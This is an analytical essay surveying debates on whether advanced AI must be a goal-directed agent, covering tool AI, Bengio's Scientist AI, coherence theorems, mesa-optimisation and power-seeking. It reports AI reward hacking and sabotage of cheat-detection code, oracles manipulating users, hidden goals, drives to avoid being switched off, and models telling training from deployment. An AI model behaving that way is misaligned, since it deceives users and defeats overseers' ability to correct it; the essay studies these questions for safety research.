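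Nobody wrote down a goal in this example, so Loosemore's objection to logical machines doesn't apply to it. The analogy is limited, though, because evolution couldn't inspect people's tastes or plan for the invention of junk food, whereas developers can test a model in unfamiliar situations and retrain it. How well this works is an empirical question. Whether very capable systems must have goals at all is a separate question.

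### An explosion without the logical machine

Loosemore accepted the claim about speed. Two years before he dismissed the dopamine drip, he and Goertzel argued in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2012) that human-level AI would very likely lead to a relatively rapid series of more intelligent systems.

In a 2011 web version of the chapter, the explosion begins when a sufficiently capable AI "turns up for work" at an AI research laboratory. Loosemore and Goertzel were mainly interested in growth to between 100 and 1,000 times human-level intelligence, and they thought this would be an explosion of sorts even if it took a century. If a thousandfold gain came entirely from faster thinking, an AI scientist could go from school physics to inventing relativity in a day.

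They considered possible bottlenecks such as investment, hardware and slow experiments. They argued that governments and companies would pay for the research once human-level AI existed, and that faster hardware could speed up thinking even without better designs. They admitted that some experiments might remain slow however intelligent the experimenter was. None of this reasoning depends on the AI having a logical core or a written goal.

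Loosemore and Goertzel's "one absolute prerequisite" for an intelligence explosion was that the AI be intelligent enough to understand its own design. In a reply printed with their chapter, the futurist Peter Bishop objected that people might build an intelligent neural network without understanding how it makes its judgements, in which case the network might not understand this either. He also pointed out that a team of AIs could do the work that Loosemore and Goertzel had given to a single machine.

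Bishop's objection is a good one if understanding a design means being able to explain every judgement the system makes. But an AI researcher, human or artificial, can improve a network by changing its training data, learning method or size and testing the result. People already build better neural networks this way without being able to explain most of what happens inside them.

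## Could a superintelligence be a tool that only gives answers?

Loosemore wanted to give machines better motives, but in 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned whether an advanced AI would need motives at all. One of his criticisms of the Singularity Institute, the research organisation where Yudkowsky worked, was that it seemed to neglect the distinction between a tool and an agent (reprinted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*).

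### Karnofsky's program

A tool AI, in Karnofsky's sense, works out and displays answers or plans but does not carry them out. His main example was Google Maps, which scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. An agent would work out the route and then drive the car. With Google Maps, a driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or go another way. Karnofsky argued that there is no reason to expect the program to trick anyone, because it is not designed to make the driver follow the route.

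In a 2011 exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, Karnofsky had written the idea out as a short program. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) quotes it. In plain English it looks roughly like this:

```
goal = whatever the user's request implies
for each possible action:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score = goal(outcome)
    if score is the highest yet: best = action
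report(best)
```

Suppose a user asks for the cheapest way to halve a hospital's waiting list. The first line turns the request into a utility function. The loop goes through possible actions, such as hiring surgeons or opening at weekends. For each one, the program predicts the outcome from a fixed set of data, scores that outcome, and stores the action if the score is the highest so far. The last line displays the winning action, with predictions for different times and assumptions.

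An agent could run the same program with `execute(best)` as its last line, and would then hire the surgeons itself.

Karnofsky's distinction between a tool and an agent depends on how the program uses its utility function, since both have one. The tool uses the function to compare hospital plans, but not to choose the most effective thing to display, so Karnofsky thought it was a category error to describe the program as wanting anything. Programmers can separate calculating from executing in nearly all existing software, and he expected the same of general AI.

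Karnofsky also denied that self-improvement would turn a tool into an agent. People could let a tool improve itself for a set number of rounds, or up to a set level of intelligence, and end up with a better tool. If that is possible, recursive self-improvement does not need the goal assumption.

Karnofsky complained that the institute had assumed otherwise. Its supporters often referred him to a 2008 paper by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, but that paper defined an artificial intelligence as a system with goals "which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world". The closest he found to an argument was an older passage by Yudkowsky, who wrote that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, because it has to plan what to learn and pick good answers out of a vast number of bad ones. Karnofsky found this vague, since existing software already does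 a lot of optimising as a tool.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky's first objection was that the loop in the program could never run, because there are far too many possible actions. Even Google Maps does not check every route. It probably uses a search method that skips unpromising routes and finds one close to the best.

Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to illustrate how much harder it is to find the best plan than to evaluate one. Anyone can count the moves in a proposed solution, so predicting and scoring a single plan is easy, but finding the shortest solution is very hard. By his account, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in at most 20. People did this by studying the puzzle's structure and inventing new algorithms. A tool that could outdo them would have to be able to do original computer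 science and write its own code.

Yudkowsky listed four components that Karnofsky had named without explaining: one that understands what the user wants, one that models the world, one that finds good plans without trying them all, and one that explains the result. An agent needs most of the same components, and he concluded that building a tool would require much the same safety specialists as building an agent. He thought it unlikely but possible that the tool wouldn't have to improve itself, and even then the specialists would be spared only some of their work.

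This argument is a good reason to think a superintelligent tool would be hard to build, but not that it would start acting by itself. A chess program needs an equally good search whether it moves the pieces or prints its advice. On the question of speed, the argument even supports Karnofsky's position, since a tool capable of original computer science could also contribute to AI research.

Another problem with the claim that such a tool would be safe is that people may be unable to check its answers. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a move, but its reason was a tree of billions of positions. A tool might similarly recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no human could check that the protein would fold as predicted. Its designers could require plans that people can understand, but the program would then also have to account for how its explanation affects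 the reader.

Yudkowsky took an example from a commenter, Viliam Bur, in which a patient asks a machine for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine answers that death is near and unavoidable. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. If the machine scored its answers by how happy they made people, it might try to persuade them to take drugs.

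Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012) makes a similar point. An efficient plan for curing all disease might consist of thousands of commands, payments and emails, which people could judge only from a summary. The rule for what counts as a good summary would therefore matter as much as an agent's utility function. If the rule favored summaries that people would later agree with, a plan to change their minds would score well.

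Whether these objections apply to Karnofsky's tool depends on what the program predicts. It could predict the effects of people carrying out a plan, or the effects of displaying a certain text. In *Superintelligence 16* (2014), part of an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, the researcher Katja Grace gave the example of a tool for making paperclips. If the tool scores plans on the assumption that people follow them, a plan that makes many paperclips but sounds appalling beats a more persuasive plan that makes fewer. If it scores texts by the number of paperclips that result from displaying them, being persuasive raises a text's score.

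Unlike Bur's machine, which scores texts, Karnofsky's program scores actions, so nothing in its design as written would lead it to deceive anyone. A contributor to the 2012 discussion *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* likewise thought that a tool would normally choose an answer separately from choosing how to present it. People could still overlook a terrible side effect in an honest answer, but the program would not have picked the answer in order to hide it.

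A system that only gives answers may still be trained to influence its readers. Training a chatbot on users' approval, for example, rewards it for the effect of its words on the reader, so it can learn to flatter. Yudkowsky's objection therefore shows that a system isn't safe just because it only displays answers, but not that every tool would manipulate its users.

Yudkowsky separately answered the charge that the institute had neglected tools. Neither Good nor the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had thought of tools as the obvious solution, and the leading AI textbook discussed the risks of AI for three and a half pages without mentioning them. Most software also acts without asking. A car's stability control, for example, corrects a skid without waiting for the driver's approval. This is a fair defence against the charge of carelessness. The overlap in machinery between tools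 and agents also helps, because the institute's work would still be useful for building tools. But neither is an argument that general AI must be an agent, which is what Karnofsky had asked for. Yudkowsky even allowed that a planning tool might turn out to be the best design.

### Bostrom's four types

Two years later, Bostrom compared four types of superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 15*, an earlier part of Grace's guide, an oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a command and waits for the next, and a sovereign pursues aims, possibly long-range ones, without waiting for commands. A tool is a system not designed to pursue goals. Bostrom's oracle can be an agent with its own goals, as long as it can act only by answering questions.

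He thought that each type could more or less do the work of the others. A genie acts as an oracle if its owner asks only for blueprints. An oracle can run a company if the owner keeps asking what to do next and always follows its answers. The types therefore differ less in what they could eventually achieve than in how people might control them. An oracle that worked as intended could still give its owner enormous power.

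Bostrom was doubtful about tools because solving hard problems would require powerful internal search and planning. In his comparison of the four types, he warned that this could lead to agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. The designers would have taken no precautions against it, because they thought they were building a tool. He argued that it might then be better to build an agent deliberately, since an openly agent-like structure can make a system more predictable and transparent.

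Grace questioned the assumption that a powerful tool must be a search process of this kind. A program could take someone's plan and describe its main consequences. Its output would be very unusual text, but the program would select it for accuracy, not for its effect on the world. The program might transform the plan directly into a description, without searching through candidates. This seems right, though it is easier to imagine a program making a forecast this way than inventing a new drug.

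A tool could also recommend creating an agent. In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Armstrong pointed out that the best plan for achieving a goal uses all of the owner's resources, including the AI. A tool asked for the fastest way to cure a disease might well recommend letting the AI run the laboratory. If the owner follows this advice, the AI becomes an agent, even though the tool never had that as a goal.

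### Do agents outcompete tools?

The essayist Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that even if people can build tool AIs, agents will outcompete them. Agents are better at acting, which makes them more valuable, and Gwern thought they would also be more intelligent.

The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a formula for how much a process gains when only part of it becomes faster. If people account for a share $h$ of the original time, and the rest becomes $s$ times as fast, then

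$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

The speed-up cannot exceed $1/h$, however large $s$ is. If a human overseer takes half the time needed for a share-trading decision, a perfect trading program can at most double the speed. Gwern also described how human advice became less useful in "advanced chess", in which people and programs play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided the games.

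The arithmetic is correct, but its importance depends on $h$. If people spend one hour deciding whether to start a training run that takes a hundred hours, removing people from the decision saves about one per cent of the time. Gwern accepted that regulation and the fear of disastrous errors could also slow the adoption of agents. The argument is a forecast about what people will buy, and companies have indeed moved towards agents. It doesn't show that a superintelligent tool is impossible.

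Gwern offered a "trivial proof" that the best agent is at least as intelligent as the best tool. An agent can always decline to act and just answer, so it can match the tool where actions are useless and beat it where they help. The argument works for ideal systems with unlimited training, and Gwern added the condition that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting. A real developer with a fixed budget might get better answers by training a system only to answer, because learning to act uses data and computing power.

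A more substantial argument is that systems learn faster if they can choose their data. Suppose a program has to find the point on a line from 0 to 1 where the label changes from "cat" to "dog". If it gets labels at random points, it needs roughly 1,000 to locate the change to within a thousandth. If it always gets the label at the middle of the remaining interval, it needs about ten, because ten halvings reduce the interval by a factor of 1,024. The advantage is usually smaller on harder problems, but it can be large.

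Systems can also direct their own computation. Gwern's examples include attention mechanisms, which let a network focus on the relevant parts of its input, programs that run longer on difficult questions, and programs that design other networks. All of these improve performance, and Gwern counts them as actions.

The notion of action in Gwern's examples is too broad to support the argument about danger. A program that halves an interval makes choices, but it has no goal that staying switched on or acquiring money would help it achieve. If choosing where to look in a picture makes a system an agent, then Karnofsky's tools are agents too, and calling them agents gives no reason to fear them. Gwern's examples show that intelligence benefits from choice, but they don't show that it needs a goal.

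Gwern's last kind of action takes place outside the system. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, first learned to predict moves from records of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never occurred in the records. Similarly, a robot arm has to learn to grip by trying something, seeing the result and trying again. It cannot learn from a collection of random movements, since hardly any of them succeed.

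This is good evidence that acting can produce knowledge that a fixed dataset lacks. But AlphaGo acted only on a simulated board, and a program can test mathematical proofs or computer code in much the same way without any wider goal. Language models also learned a wide range of skills by predicting a fixed collection of text, before developers rewarded them for anything. Tools can therefore learn more from fixed data than Gwern's account suggests.

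Building an AI to make predictions doesn't guarantee that it won't act as an agent, either. Gwern thought the risk of a tool containing agent-like planning was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, an early large language model, proved good at imitating agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that engineers can't keep AIs docile just by wanting to, because training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven.

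### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) contains the most developed recent proposal for a tool, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is developing the idea. An overview listed on LawZero's *Research* page describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act. The plan is to increase intelligence while limiting goals and the means to act.

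In July 2026 the group published a formal argument for the system's safety, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). One of the design's two main features is "contextualization", which separates facts from claims. If someone writes online that they would do anything to stay alive, the sentence enters the training data as a record that this person wrote it. An ordinary language model learns to produce such sentences, whereas the Scientist AI has to explain why someone would write them, so it can learn about the desire to survive without imitating it.

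The other is "consequence invariance", which means training never rewards the predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. A forecast that a bank will fail can lead customers to withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail. If developers rewarded forecasts that came true, the system could learn to make self-fulfilling ones. The Scientist AI learns from a fixed set of data, so it gains nothing from causing a bank run. It can still predict what its own forecast would do. If a pessimistic forecast and an optimistic one would each come true once published, separate code chooses between them by rules that people can inspect. This addresses Yudkowsky's worry about answers chosen for their effect on the user.

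A guardrail would also withhold any answer that the predictor expects to raise the odds of a specified harm by too much. The remaining danger is a predictor that has somehow learned to underestimate that harm. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the probability of getting one:

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Suppose untrained predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply this share. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ were one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ were a thousand, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

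The proof is short, but it is harder to establish whether the two numbers are small, and according to the paper neither can be computed directly in practice. The paper argues that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. For example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot might have to approve 100 harmful messages to each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 made any particular error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$.

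Bengio and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. The illustration is probably misleading, though, because one mistaken belief about how manipulation works could produce all 10,000 errors at once. They propose testing their claim by training many predictors and looking for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but finding none would not prove it.

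The argument has other limits: it sets out requirements for contextualization but no finished method, and it does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the predictor. Bengio and colleagues accept that the network might contain beliefs it cannot put into words, and they rely on the rarity argument to rule out a hidden goal-seeker there. Another LawZero study found that ordinary language models could detect when researchers masked or added noise to their internal activity. Developers sometimes use such masking only in training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could learn to tell training from use, which would make tests for hidden goals less reliable.

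The LessWrong post *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons, and that a successful Scientist AI would have the same kind of alignment failures as an agent. Consequence invariance partly answers the second objection because it removes one well-understood way of training a system to pursue outcomes. Whether this is enough has not been tested.

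Bengio and colleagues also consider whether agents would outcompete such a system. They reply that separate, inspectable code could search databases, run simulations and call other programs for the predictor, and that any learned component choosing these steps should aim only at better predictions. This answers Gwern's point about choosing data, at least in principle. It doesn't settle how the system would compare with a rival that learns from the results of its actions, because training the predictor that way would break the rule its safety depends on.

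### A tool that advises AI researchers

A tool can speed up AI research without outperforming agents if it gives researchers better ideas than they would have had otherwise, and some of those ideas can improve the tool. Karnofsky expected people to be able to run this process, and the 2025 proposal lists helping to build smarter AI among the Scientist AI's three main uses. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero likewise expects the Scientist AI to accelerate research, including in AI safety, by generating hypotheses.

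How much a tool that only gives answers could speed up AI research depends on how long the rest of the work takes. Suppose one round of research takes 100 days, with 60 for ideas and programming, 30 for experiments, and 10 for people to read the results and decide what to do next. A tool that did the ideas and programming instantly would cut the round to 40 days, making research 2.5 times as fast. An agent that also read the results and made the decisions instantly would cut it to 30 days, or 3.3 times as fast. The 30 days of experiments would slow both systems more than the 10 days of human work would slow the tool.

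If better methods or faster computers cut the experiments to three days, a round would take 13 days with the tool and three with the agent. Research would then be about 8 times as fast with the tool and 33 times as fast with the agent. People could narrow this gap by approving a week of experiments at once, but they would then know less about each experiment. Human oversight is therefore compatible with very fast progress, but it slows research by a larger factor as everything else speeds up, and the temptation to remove it grows.

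The researchers could also use the tool's advice to build an autonomous agent rather than a better tool. If they ask for the best way to train one, an honest and disinterested predictor can give them the answer, unless its guardrail blocks it.

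## Must a very capable system pursue goals?

Choosing to build a tool would matter little if every sufficiently capable system turned into an agent anyway. Stephen Omohundro predicted something close to this in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), the paper that Karnofsky criticised. He argued that any sufficiently advanced AI will have certain "drives", such as protecting itself, acquiring resources and keeping its goals unchanged, unless its designers counteract them.

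### Paying to go in circles

In a talk on the paper, later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), Omohundro predicted that learning and self-improvement would make almost every powerful AI "converge on a particular architecture". The AI would have an explicit utility function and protect it from changes. Even a chess robot would try to stop people from unplugging it, because it can't win games while it is off. Omohundro didn't assume that AIs would start with this architecture. They could start as neural networks, theorem provers or anything else, and he argued that they would still end up alike.

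The reason comes from economics. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, illustrates it with fruit. Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot, and will pay a penny for each improvement. It starts with an apple and £10. A trader swaps the apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for the original apple, charging a penny each time. The agent now has the same apple and £9.97. After 333 rounds it has the apple and one penny, although it considered every trade an improvement.

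No utility function over the three items fits these preferences. It would have to satisfy

$$u(\text{banana}) > u(\text{apple}), \quad u(\text{carrot}) > u(\text{banana}), \quad u(\text{apple}) > u(\text{carrot})$$

which together make $u(\text{apple})$ greater than itself. An agent that ranks the items consistently, in any order, reaches its favourite and stops trading.

The absence of such cycles is one of four conditions in a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) presents the theorem in terms of preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two lotteries, and transitivity rules out cycles. Continuity rules out abrupt reversals when probabilities change slightly. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion,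 doesn't change which the agent prefers. An agent that meets all four conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

The coherence argument combines this theorem with the story of the trader. Agents that violate the conditions can lose money for nothing, and capable agents don't let this happen, so capable agents will act like expected utility maximisers. Omohundro thought that competitors and natural selection would remove only the inconsistencies that somebody was already exploiting. A self-improving AI, he thought, would examine its own structure for every possible weakness and repair those it could fix without using too many resources. In his version, the self-modification assumption therefore helps to support the goal assumption.

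But as Karnofsky noticed, Omohundro built goals into his definition of an intelligent system. He starts with an agent and concludes that it will become a more consistent agent. His argument gives no reason to think a system without a goal would acquire one.

### Any behaviour maximises something

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the theorem doesn't establish goal-directedness. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* restates the objection in two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. So a system can maximise a utility function without having a goal in the ordinary sense.

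The agent with the apple shows why the first premise is true. Suppose a utility function gives the agent one point for each trade it actually makes, at the time it makes it, and nothing for any other action. Its three trades earn three points and any other course of action earns at most two, so the agent maximises utility. Bales offers a less artificial description, in which the agent wants a banana at one time, a carrot at the next and an apple after that, much like someone who pays for a varied diet.

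Shah also imagined a robot that only twitches. It perfectly maximises a function that rewards exactly the movements it makes, and if it breaks down, the function can reward breaking down at that moment. So the robot has no reason to seize a power station to keep itself running.

Drexler made the related point that a system performing a bounded task can satisfy the consistency conditions trivially. For example, a translation program could rank all possible translations of a contract with perfect consistency and print the best one it finds within a minute. The ranking covers only translations of that contract, so consistency doesn't require the program to have any preference about who owns the computer tomorrow.

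*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) also argues against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Training is the most natural way to make the connection. If developers score a delivery robot on the parcels it delivers, training will penalise driving in circles, even though some utility function rewards it.

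This reply is reasonable, but it assumes that developers score outcomes, which is not part of the theorem. Shah thought that people would probably build goal-directed systems and denied only that the theorem shows this. Bales likewise concludes that "maximises expected utility" predicts nothing until someone explains which utility functions an AI is likely to have. For instance, one might argue that these functions will be fairly simple because simple functions are easier to compute. That claim would be about AI development and would need evidence.

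### Does competition make machines consistent?

Bales also doubts that capable systems must satisfy all four conditions. Nobody has found a sequence of trades that guarantees a loss to an agent that violates continuity. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of some bad outcome, and also pay a penny to avoid a 0.01 per cent risk or any smaller one. This may be odd, but the agent gets a lower risk in return for each penny. The philosopher Elliott Thornley also disputes the argument for completeness, though Bales suspects that the argument succeeds.

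Successful organisations often tolerate preferences that expose them to a guaranteed loss. Suppose three board members vote on projects X, Y and Z. Alice ranks them Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. The board's preferences therefore form a cycle, although each member's are consistent. Companies still decide by majority vote despite fierce competition, presumably because nobody exploits the cycle or because voting has other advantages.

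Someone can exploit a cycle in an agent's preferences only if they know those preferences and can supply the goods. Bales points out that people usually take advantage of one another by other means, such as lies, threats or better knowledge of the stock market, and consistent preferences don't protect against these. Consistency also takes effort that developers could put into making the system better at something else, and computing exact expected utilities is intractable for an agent with a detailed picture of the world.

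An AI with inconsistent preferences also has some reason not to design a consistent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A consistent successor has to lack at least one of these preferences, so it might prefer A to C. It would then pay to exchange C for A, which the first AI would regard as paying to become worse off.

Not every repair of inconsistent preferences works. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines a system that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a conflict about oranges and pears and decides to value them equally. It now values bananas, oranges and pears equally, but it still prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, so its preferences are still circular. Grace guesses that such failures are rarer than successful repairs.

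Bales accepts that development will probably push AI systems towards consistency, especially in situations that they often face and in which somebody might exploit them. This is a much weaker claim than Omohundro's prediction that almost all powerful systems will converge on one architecture.

### What developers and customers select for

A better argument for expecting agents starts from how people build and choose AI systems. According to Bengio and colleagues, a language model that only learns the distribution of human text isn't goal-directed, but developers usually make it goal-directed afterwards by training it to follow instructions and rewarding answers that people prefer. Levine calls reinforcement learning the dominant technique for training AI agents. This technique scores a system's actions with a numerical reward, so the training itself has an explicit objective.

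The harness around a model can add more agency. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives the example of language agents, which plan and act towards an objective that a user states in ordinary words. Tarsney thinks it is not at all obvious that a capable system must be an agent, but expects people to build agents because agents could do work that people now do. Gwern's argument that agents will outcompete tools is a similar forecast.

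This selection already favours systems that can keep to a task for a long time. Levine reports that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete about half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person, had grown from seconds to about sixteen hours as of May 2026. To finish such a task, a system has to keep track of an aim and recover from its mistakes, but it doesn't need goals about what happens after the task is done.

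Grace distinguishes between kinds of goal-directedness. One kind is that of a utility maximiser, which always does whatever best serves a single function, given its beliefs. It therefore has a reason to control anything that gives it leverage. For example, a person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube become rivals if there isn't enough energy for both projects, even though red cubes would satisfy them both.

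Grace calls a system a "pseudo-agent" if it pushes towards a goal but doesn't take every opportunity to achieve it. Every physical agent is a pseudo-agent to some degree, because perfect maximisation would take too much computation. An ordinary thermostat is at one end of the range. Levine points out that if someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will chill the room and call for more cooling as the temperature falls. At the other end, Grace imagines a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by rebuilding the house, paying for research and running a mining empire.

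Grace thinks there may be many useful systems nearer the thermostat. A household robot could follow a huge number of rules such as "if you are in the hallway, move north" and reliably tidy the house. It would not look for strange new ways to make houses tidy, and nothing in its rules would lead it to make itself more consistent.

Customers want a system that can take an objective and achieve it, which favours some goal-directedness. But they also have a reason to avoid a near-perfect maximiser if it does damage whenever its goal is slightly wrong. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways. Grace therefore expects the market to settle on moderately goal-directed systems. These would probably still be more goal-directed than is good for society, since buyers don't bear all the harm.

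How far ahead an agent's goals extend matters too. A player who cares only about winning a timed chess game should not spend that time raising money for better chess training. Grace notes that people often plan years ahead but rarely a century, so there may be little demand for AI with goals about the distant future. Such goals could still arise by accident.

Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein replied in 2022 that a slightly different version of the argument that AI is dangerous avoids most of the gaps Grace identifies. A defender of the argument doesn't need to assume that the AI is a perfect maximiser. The owner of a company might want an AI to find strategies that nobody has written down, and to find new ones when a supplier goes bankrupt. A system that only follows a list of reflexes is unlikely to do this. Grace also concedes that humans, who are only pseudo-agents, resemble utility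 maximisers closely enough to be alarming.

It is harder to establish how much agency a disaster would require. Grace observes that much of the argument also applies to corporations, which pursue goals that differ from humanity's, seek power and can do things that no individual can. They cause serious problems, but few people expect them to exterminate humanity. A defender of the argument can answer that the people in a corporation limit what it does. Grace replies that the argument about AI must then include this difference. That is fair, and a defender can partly meet this demand, because a company staffed entirely by machines would lack the same restraint.

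The intermediate kind of agent might be enough for AI research. A program could have the sole goal of reducing errors in this month's model, run experiments for four weeks, and leave the next project to the people who use it. It would be an agent for those four weeks. If its work produced a program that was better at research, progress could accelerate without anyone building a system with long-term goals.

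### Learned optimisation

Training could also produce a goal that nobody chose. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues distinguished training, which searches for weights that score well, from any search that the trained network performs itself. If a task has too many situations for a network to memorise an answer to each, the best-scoring network might be one that searches through possible actions as it runs. They called such a network a "mesa-optimiser".

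The network's search would need its own objective, but training rewards only behaviour that scores well on the training tasks. Several objectives could produce such behaviour, as in Yudkowsky's example of the smiles. In the worst case, which Grace also considers, the network understands its situation and behaves as its developers want only until it is free to pursue something else.

Levine warns against assuming that a system trained on a reward will seek that reward, and cites experiments by Langosco and colleagues. In one, a program learned to run past obstacles to a coin at the far right of each level of a game. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the program often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. It could still get past obstacles but had not learned the intended goal. This is good evidence that a learned aim can differ from the one developers reward, although the program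 could have behaved this way without any internal search.

Later experiments looked for the search itself. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, where a careless push can make the level unsolvable. Nobody had programmed the network to plan. The researchers could predict the routes it would take and the directions it would push boxes from its internal activity. They could also watch it improve these plans before acting, and when they altered the activity, its moves changed to match.

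Language models plan ahead too, at least over short distances. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing a rhyming couplet, represented candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" before it began the second line. When they suppressed the model's representation of "rabbit", it wrote a line that led to a different ending.

Both experiments support the hypothesis's claim that training can produce planning without anyone designing it, but they are not evidence for its claim about a separate objective. The Sokoban network planned how to put boxes on targets, which is what its developers had rewarded.

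An experiment Anthropic published in November 2025 bears more directly on unintended aims. Researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where cheating worked. Once the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as sabotaging code meant to detect cheating. Much of this wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. This suggests that the model had learned something about what sort of character it was playing. It is weaker evidence that the model searches for ways to achieve a fixed objective.

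None of these experiments found that planning towards a lasting private goal is the usual result of training a capable system.

### Would an agent with unknown goals seek power?

Even if training produces an agent whose goals nobody knows, instrumental convergence is supposed to make its behaviour predictable, because money and survival help with almost any goal. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests this idea on an imaginary superintelligence, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that Sia has desires and that they are random, but notes that a system might have intellect without desires, and that training Sia for a task could make her more likely to want to do it.

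Something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many goals, but trying to become one would take too much time and probably fail. If Sia only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to acquire resources would delay the delivery. One might answer that a superintelligence could acquire resources with very little downside. Gallow replies that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this answer already assumes something about Sia's desires.

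Gallow does find that random desires favour some choices. Sia would tend to leave less to chance, preserve her desires, and choose actions that give her more choices later. As an example of the last tendency, suppose Sia is equally likely to prefer any one of three outcomes to the other two. If the left door leads to the first outcome and the right door lets her choose between the other two, she will take the right door with probability two thirds.

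A preference for more choices is not quite the same as a preference for power or survival, though they may favour the same option in a particular decision. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or cognitive enhancement, and concludes that the biases he does find only weakly support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

Even the bias towards preserving desires is disputed. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that a rational agent need not preserve its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, and so isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. This seems a good point about what rationality requires. It is less reassuring as a prediction, since a machine like Häggström's paperclip maximiser would still tend to keep its goal.

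Mathematical work has not settled the question. Tarsney notes that existing theorems about power-seeking make substantial assumptions, for example that an agent maximises a sum of rewards over time or divides resources between regions according to particular rules. Thorstad raises five challenges to such theorems in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Thorstad (2026) examines the leading defences of instrumental convergence in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* and concludes that none establishes a version strong enough to support the argument that AI will disempower humanity.

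Tarsney defends a more modest version. He assumes an expected utility maximiser with random goals that moves through a tree of choices and chance events, and he defines power in several ways. Under each definition, power is to some degree a convergent goal. But in many situations, no such definition can rank the agent's options. For example, if the left door leads to a choice between A and B, and the right door to a choice between C and D, counting options gives no reason to expect the agent to choose one door over the other.

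Instrumental convergence is a better guide to an agent's behaviour when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome would have a reason to take that opportunity whatever it wanted, provided it didn't have to give up too much in the attempt. A fast take-off could therefore increase the danger from an AI's aims. If it put one agent far ahead of everybody else, that agent's behaviour would be easier to predict in this way than that of an equally capable agent with many strong rivals.

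## Can AI research speed itself up without a self-improving agent?

A fast take-off might not put one agent ahead of everybody else, because it might not involve a self-improving agent. K. Eric Drexler argued this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He accepted that AI could speed up its own development with "no obvious limits", but he expected the improvement to happen across AI research, without any system rewriting itself.

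### Automating research one task at a time

Drexler starts from the premise that progress in AI will gradually make it possible to automate every task that people do. Those tasks include the parts of AI research that people still do, so he concludes that all of AI research can gradually be automated, including the research that produces this progress.

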